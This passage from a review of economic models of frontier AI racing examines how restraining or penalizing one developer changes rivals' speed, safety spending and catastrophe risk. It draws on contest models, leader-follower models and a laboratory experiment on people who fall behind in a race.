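> θ > α/β

Here α is the percentage gain in safety from 1% more compute spent on safety, β is the percentage gain in performance from 1% more compute spent on performance, and θ is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1%. If compute is equally productive in both uses, a higher price helps only when θ is above 1. Otherwise, developers' cuts to safety spending outweigh the benefit of building less powerful systems.

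Jensen and colleagues checked most of their claims by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, and did not prove them in general. The many exceptions they found still show that helping the more careful developer isn't always the safer policy.

### When one of three labs slows down

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how strongly rivals would react to one lab's restraint. In the paper's scenario, three labs start with a model that automates machine-learning engineering and race to build one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its compute on safety research and decides how to divide the rest between serving customers and researching more capable models. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

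The model tracks the *hazard*, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has happened yet. More capable AI systems and faster progress both raise it, and safety knowledge lowers it. Delay therefore has a drawback as well as a benefit, since labs learn more about safety before reaching each level of capability but also spend longer with dangerous systems in use.

Being early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. If lab n finishes after Tₙ months, its chance of winning is

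> pₙ = e^(−κTₙ) / Σ e^(−κTₘ)

where the sum covers every lab in the race. This is the same logit formula that economists use for customers' choices, with early arrival in place of a product's appeal. The value of κ determines how much a head start is worth. Gan sets it at 0.075, so finishing a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by about 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, which makes speed valuable without making the race winner-take-all.

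A lab that considers waiting one more month has to weigh the reduction in hazard against what it gives up. It will wait only if the month reduces the total hazard, added up over the whole race, by at least

> Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The first term is Nr because each lab bears the full loss from its own delay but counts only the 1/N of the safety benefit that reflects its own stake. The second term is the value of what it would lose to its N − 1 rivals by delaying.

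With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3% a month. If a rule slowed all the labs equally, none would lose its place in the race, so together they would accept any month of delay worth at least 0.25%. Most of the pressure to hurry therefore comes from competition between the labs, and one lab slowing down alone does not remove it.

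The table shows what happens when one lab limits its research and the other two respond. The last column compares the resulting fall in risk with the fall if all three labs followed the same limit.

| Restrained lab's research, % of compute | Rivals' research, % of compute | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if all three follow the limit | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (no restraint) | 50 | 75% | 75% | |
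| 10 | 46 | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5 | 44 | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06 | 35 | 57% | 6% | 27% |

When one lab almost stops its research, its rivals also slow down modestly, contrary to what the claim about penalties would suggest. If they had stayed at 50%, the model's formulas imply that the risk would still have fallen to about 61%, so most of the improvement comes from the restrained lab's own inactivity. A common rule reduces the risk far more because it also restrains the other two-thirds of the industry.

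### When rivals speed up instead

Rivals slow down in that example because a competitor's withdrawal improves their odds of winning. A lab that already expects to win has less to gain from extra speed and more to lose from a catastrophe. But better odds can also encourage a lab to speed up if it previously thought it had little chance.

Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the prize. Let Π be the prize and B the value a lab keeps even if it loses. When the labs start level and one slows slightly, Gan shows that the others slow down if

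> Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if the ratio is smaller. With two labs, the right-hand side is zero, so any prize is large enough to make the other lab slow down. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times what a loser keeps, and with five, more than 15 times. Rivals are therefore more likely to speed up in a crowded race, or in one where losers still have good businesses.

Gan's main example has three labs and a ratio of exactly 3, so rivals don't respond to slight restraint by one lab and slow down only when it holds back a lot. Nobody has measured the ratio for actual AI developers, and it could easily be above or below the threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all earn large revenues without having won any final prize, which might put the ratio below it.

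The numbers depend heavily on the starting assumptions. The 75% risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the labs would spend half their compute on research. If the risk at full speed is 25% and κ is adjusted to match, the hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month. The labs still race faster than they would under a common rule, but agreeing on one would prevent much less harm.

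A common rule also has to limit how fast labs develop AI. If all three labs had to spend 25% of their compute on safety but faced no speed limit, they would raise their research spending from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall to 54%, not much lower than when one lab almost stops. Gan makes the same criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but it is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

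### If the restrained lab is the safer one

The three labs in Gan's model are equally dangerous, so each produces a third of the hazard when they go at the same speed. Stopping a safer lab would remove less of it. If that lab produced a tenth of the hazard and its rivals didn't react, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 71%. The risk falls even then because every lab in the model adds danger and none protects the public from the others.

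A safer lab could reduce danger in two ways that the model leaves out. It might share safety research that its rivals use, so slowing it would leave everyone less prepared. It might also win the race ahead of a more dangerous lab. If the main danger comes from whichever lab wins, slowing the safer lab reduces risk only if its rivals slow down or take more precautions.

The lab that holds back in Gan's model also does so by choice and keeps all its computing power, whereas a penalized developer may try just as hard as before with less money. The competitor clauses in some safety policies could also let a penalized developer lower its safeguards in response.

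The contest formula gives some idea of how hard each lab would then try. The extra value of saving a month is proportional to

> p(1 − p) / (B + Πp)

where p is the lab's chance of winning. Suppose a penalty cuts one lab's chance from a third to a fifth and raises the other two labs' chances to two-fifths each. With the prize at three times B, the reward for speed falls by 10% for the penalized lab and by about 2% for its rivals. In this model, then, a lab that falls behind is more likely to become discouraged than desperate.

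### A restrained leader and a racing follower

A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), models a situation closer to the one that critics of penalties fear. The country with the leading AI program faces a follower that starts six months behind, builds up safety knowledge half as fast, and races regardless of what the leader does. The paper assumes that whoever finishes first ends the danger from both programs. The table shows how different restrictions on the leader change the total risk and how much of it comes from each country.

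| Restriction on the leader | Total risk | From the leader | From the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| 12-month pause, with research compute moved to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| 12-month pause, with all compute moved to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% |
| 5% of compute for research and 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| Research must use models from some months earlier | 87% | 51% | 36% |
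| Monthly limit on risk | 97% | 49% | 47% |

Both restrictions at the bottom slow the leader mostly near the end of the race, when the models are most dangerous. The follower almost catches up at that point, so two programs are in the riskiest stage instead of one. A regulator who watched only the leader would think the restrictions had worked, because without the follower, the requirement to use older models cuts the leader's risk from 75% to 68%, and the monthly limit cuts it to 65%. These results are the strongest support in any of these models for the idea that restraining a careful developer can backfire.

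Both pauses happen at the start and reduce total risk. The second pause resembles a penalty that stops research without adding safety work. The leader loses its lead, but risk still falls somewhat, partly because the model assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute. The timing of a penalty may therefore matter as much as which developer it hits.

Pausing early is also less costly than it looks because the follower depends on the leader. In this example, about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leading country. When the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy. In a simplified version with steady progress, if u is the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own, catching up takes

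> (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

times as long as the original lead. With u = 4, a six-month lead takes about 12 months to close. A follower that copied nothing would need only six. A penalty on a leading developer could thus slow rivals that imitate it, while barely affecting those that do their own research.

These results assume that the follower becomes harmless once the leader finishes. If the follower stays dangerous until it finishes too, the total risk is 99% without restrictions and 94% with the safety-focused pause. Gan also fixes the follower's strategy in advance, so the table can't show whether the follower would slow down in response to the leader's restraint.

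### Leaders and followers that react to each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment. Society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a steady rate, and danger arises when the leading firm gets ahead of that ability. The other firm adds no risk until it takes the lead, so only slowing the leader reduces risk immediately.

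Two patterns are especially important. In one, which the paper calls pacing, the follower always races to catch up, and the leader may slow down to let it. Once the two firms are level near the safety threshold, both advance only as fast as safety does. In the other, both firms race forever. Which of these patterns can last depends on three numbers: g, the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed; α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits; and β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

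| Danger of racing (effective hazard) | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing by both |

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In one example the hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so the outcome depends on what the leader expects its rival to do. Against a rival that will never stop racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races, so it races. It would slow down if it expected the rival to slow down after catching up.

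A penalty on the leader would let the follower catch up sooner. Whether the firms then pace or race depends on what they expect each other to do, which a penalty alone doesn't determine. The paper also gives both firms the same safety threshold. If the follower were less careful, its models would become dangerous at a lower level of capability, and helping it catch up could raise the risk even if both firms slowed down afterward.

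*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, examines what a firm does when its rival stops for good. The remaining firm compares how fast further development would raise its profits with the risk of disaster. If progress raises profits by 2% a month but carries a 3% monthly risk of disaster, the firm stops too, because a disaster would wipe out everything it already earns. If progress raises profits by 4% a month, it continues alone until the risk outweighs the gain. When the danger is high enough, forcing one developer to stop could therefore lead the other to stop.

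That effect depends on the firm knowing that its rival has stopped. If the firm learns this too late, both firms may keep racing until there is a disaster. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models was public within hours, but it stopped only sales, not research. OpenAI had no reason to believe that Anthropic had stopped developing better models, so the order could not have reassured OpenAI as the theory requires.

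Both papers by Fudenberg and Koh treat openness as helpful, whereas Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other later, so each has a reason to hold back as long as it can see the other doing the same. This seems more realistic for AI developers, who release models repeatedly and watch each other closely. If penalties make developers more secretive, they could also make mutual restraint harder to sustain.

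### The number of competitors

A penalty can change how many developers are in the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they devote more of those resources to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

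Gan also finds that racing gets worse with more competitors, although each lab in his model keeps its own compute. Two labs spend 11% of their compute on research and face a 53% risk, three spend 50% and face a 75% risk, and four spend 95% and face an 81% risk. A penalty that drove one developer out might therefore reduce racing, even if that developer was somewhat safer than the others. A penalty that only weakened the developer could make racing worse if its former customers' money turned a struggling company into a serious contender.

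Taking away a developer's resources doesn't reliably make it safer. In the AGI model, the effect of resources depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. Below that number, firms expect to benefit from reaching AGI, and more resources for each firm reduce the risk because firms can do more safety work. Above it, more resources increase the risk, and firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a University of Chicago summary (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

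The result about resources concerns all firms at once, so it doesn't directly predict what happens when a government weakens one. A more relevant finding, reported by UChicago Harris, is that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down as well. Government orders are more convincing than voluntary pledges because a company can't quietly abandon them. However, an order would have this effect only if it limited the company's speed or required more safety work, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic did neither.

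Competition can also make companies too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines when companies release AI products whose safety is uncertain. A company may rush to be first, or it may wait to learn from what happens to a rival's product. Penalizing the first company to release a product could encourage the others to wait longer, or it could let one of them be first instead. The paper finds that harmful rushing is more likely when companies' technologies are similar.

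### When customers pay for accidents

In all these models, developers give something up when they invest in safety. But customers often want safe products, especially if they bear the losses when something goes wrong. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. When the language model gives bad advice or insults someone, the businesses suffer damage to their reputations or pay fines.

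The cost of accidents in the model is proportional to

> b / n^β

where n is the effective amount of data used for safety training, b is the cost when n is 1, and β measures how quickly training helps. If β is 0.5, four times as much data cuts accident costs in half. Customers will pay more for the safer model, so the developer earns something from its precautions even if nobody holds it responsible for the accidents.

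Customers' own losses from accidents could limit how many leave a careful developer. Suppose a bank pays developer A $10 per thousand tasks and loses another $1 to accidents. Developer C charges $8, but its accidents cost the bank $5. A costs the bank $11 in total and C costs $13, so a penalty would have to raise A's price by more than $2 before the bank gained by switching. C would also have a reason to become safer if it wanted the bank's business.

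The market still provides too little safety in some cases. Tsoy finds that the developer may invest too little because its customers keep part of the benefit, although competing businesses tend to invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's profits. Legal minimums for either side increase safety in this model, whereas a weak minimum could backfire in the supply-chain model by Laufer and colleagues. But if the minimums are strict enough, the developer may leave the market.

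Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, and for good reason. A bank notices when a chatbot gives its customers bad advice, but it has no similar way to notice that a developer has weak safeguards against bioweapons, and it would bear only a tiny part of any resulting harm. The main version of the model also has just one developer, so it doesn't show how customers would choose between rivals after a penalty.

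### How people behave when they fall behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested some of these ideas on people. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round.

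The researchers varied the risk of unsafe development between groups, so that a player who always chose it faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback. Before the experiment, they registered a prediction that people would behave more safely when the risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. They also predicted that people's general willingness to take risks would affect their choices, but it had no significant effect.

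The finding in the paper's title came from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Trailing players chose unsafe development more often. In the fullest statistical model, after a round in which both players had chosen safely, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%. The evidence for this is thin, because the result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance (p = 0.113) when the model left out players' first-round choices.

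The effect also depended on both players' previous choices. When a player had just chosen unsafe development and the opponent had not, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were further ahead more likely to choose it again. The data therefore offer some support for the idea that a careful player cuts corners after falling behind, but not for a general rule that trailing makes people reckless.

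Players' responses to their opponents were clearer. In the same model, when the players were level and a player had just chosen safely, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the player's odds of choosing unsafe development next by about 80% (p = 0.002). If developers behave this way, the greatest danger from a penalty may come after the first company lowers its standards, because others could copy it.

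The game is a limited model of competition between AI companies because an unsafe choice put only the player who made it at risk, whereas a catastrophe would harm everyone. Players also fell behind because of their own and their opponents' choices, so trailing players may have differed from leading ones in other ways. A better test of the claim about penalties would set a randomly chosen player back a few steps partway through the race. Comparing both players' later choices with those in races without a penalty would show whether the penalized player became less careful and whether the opponent became more careful.
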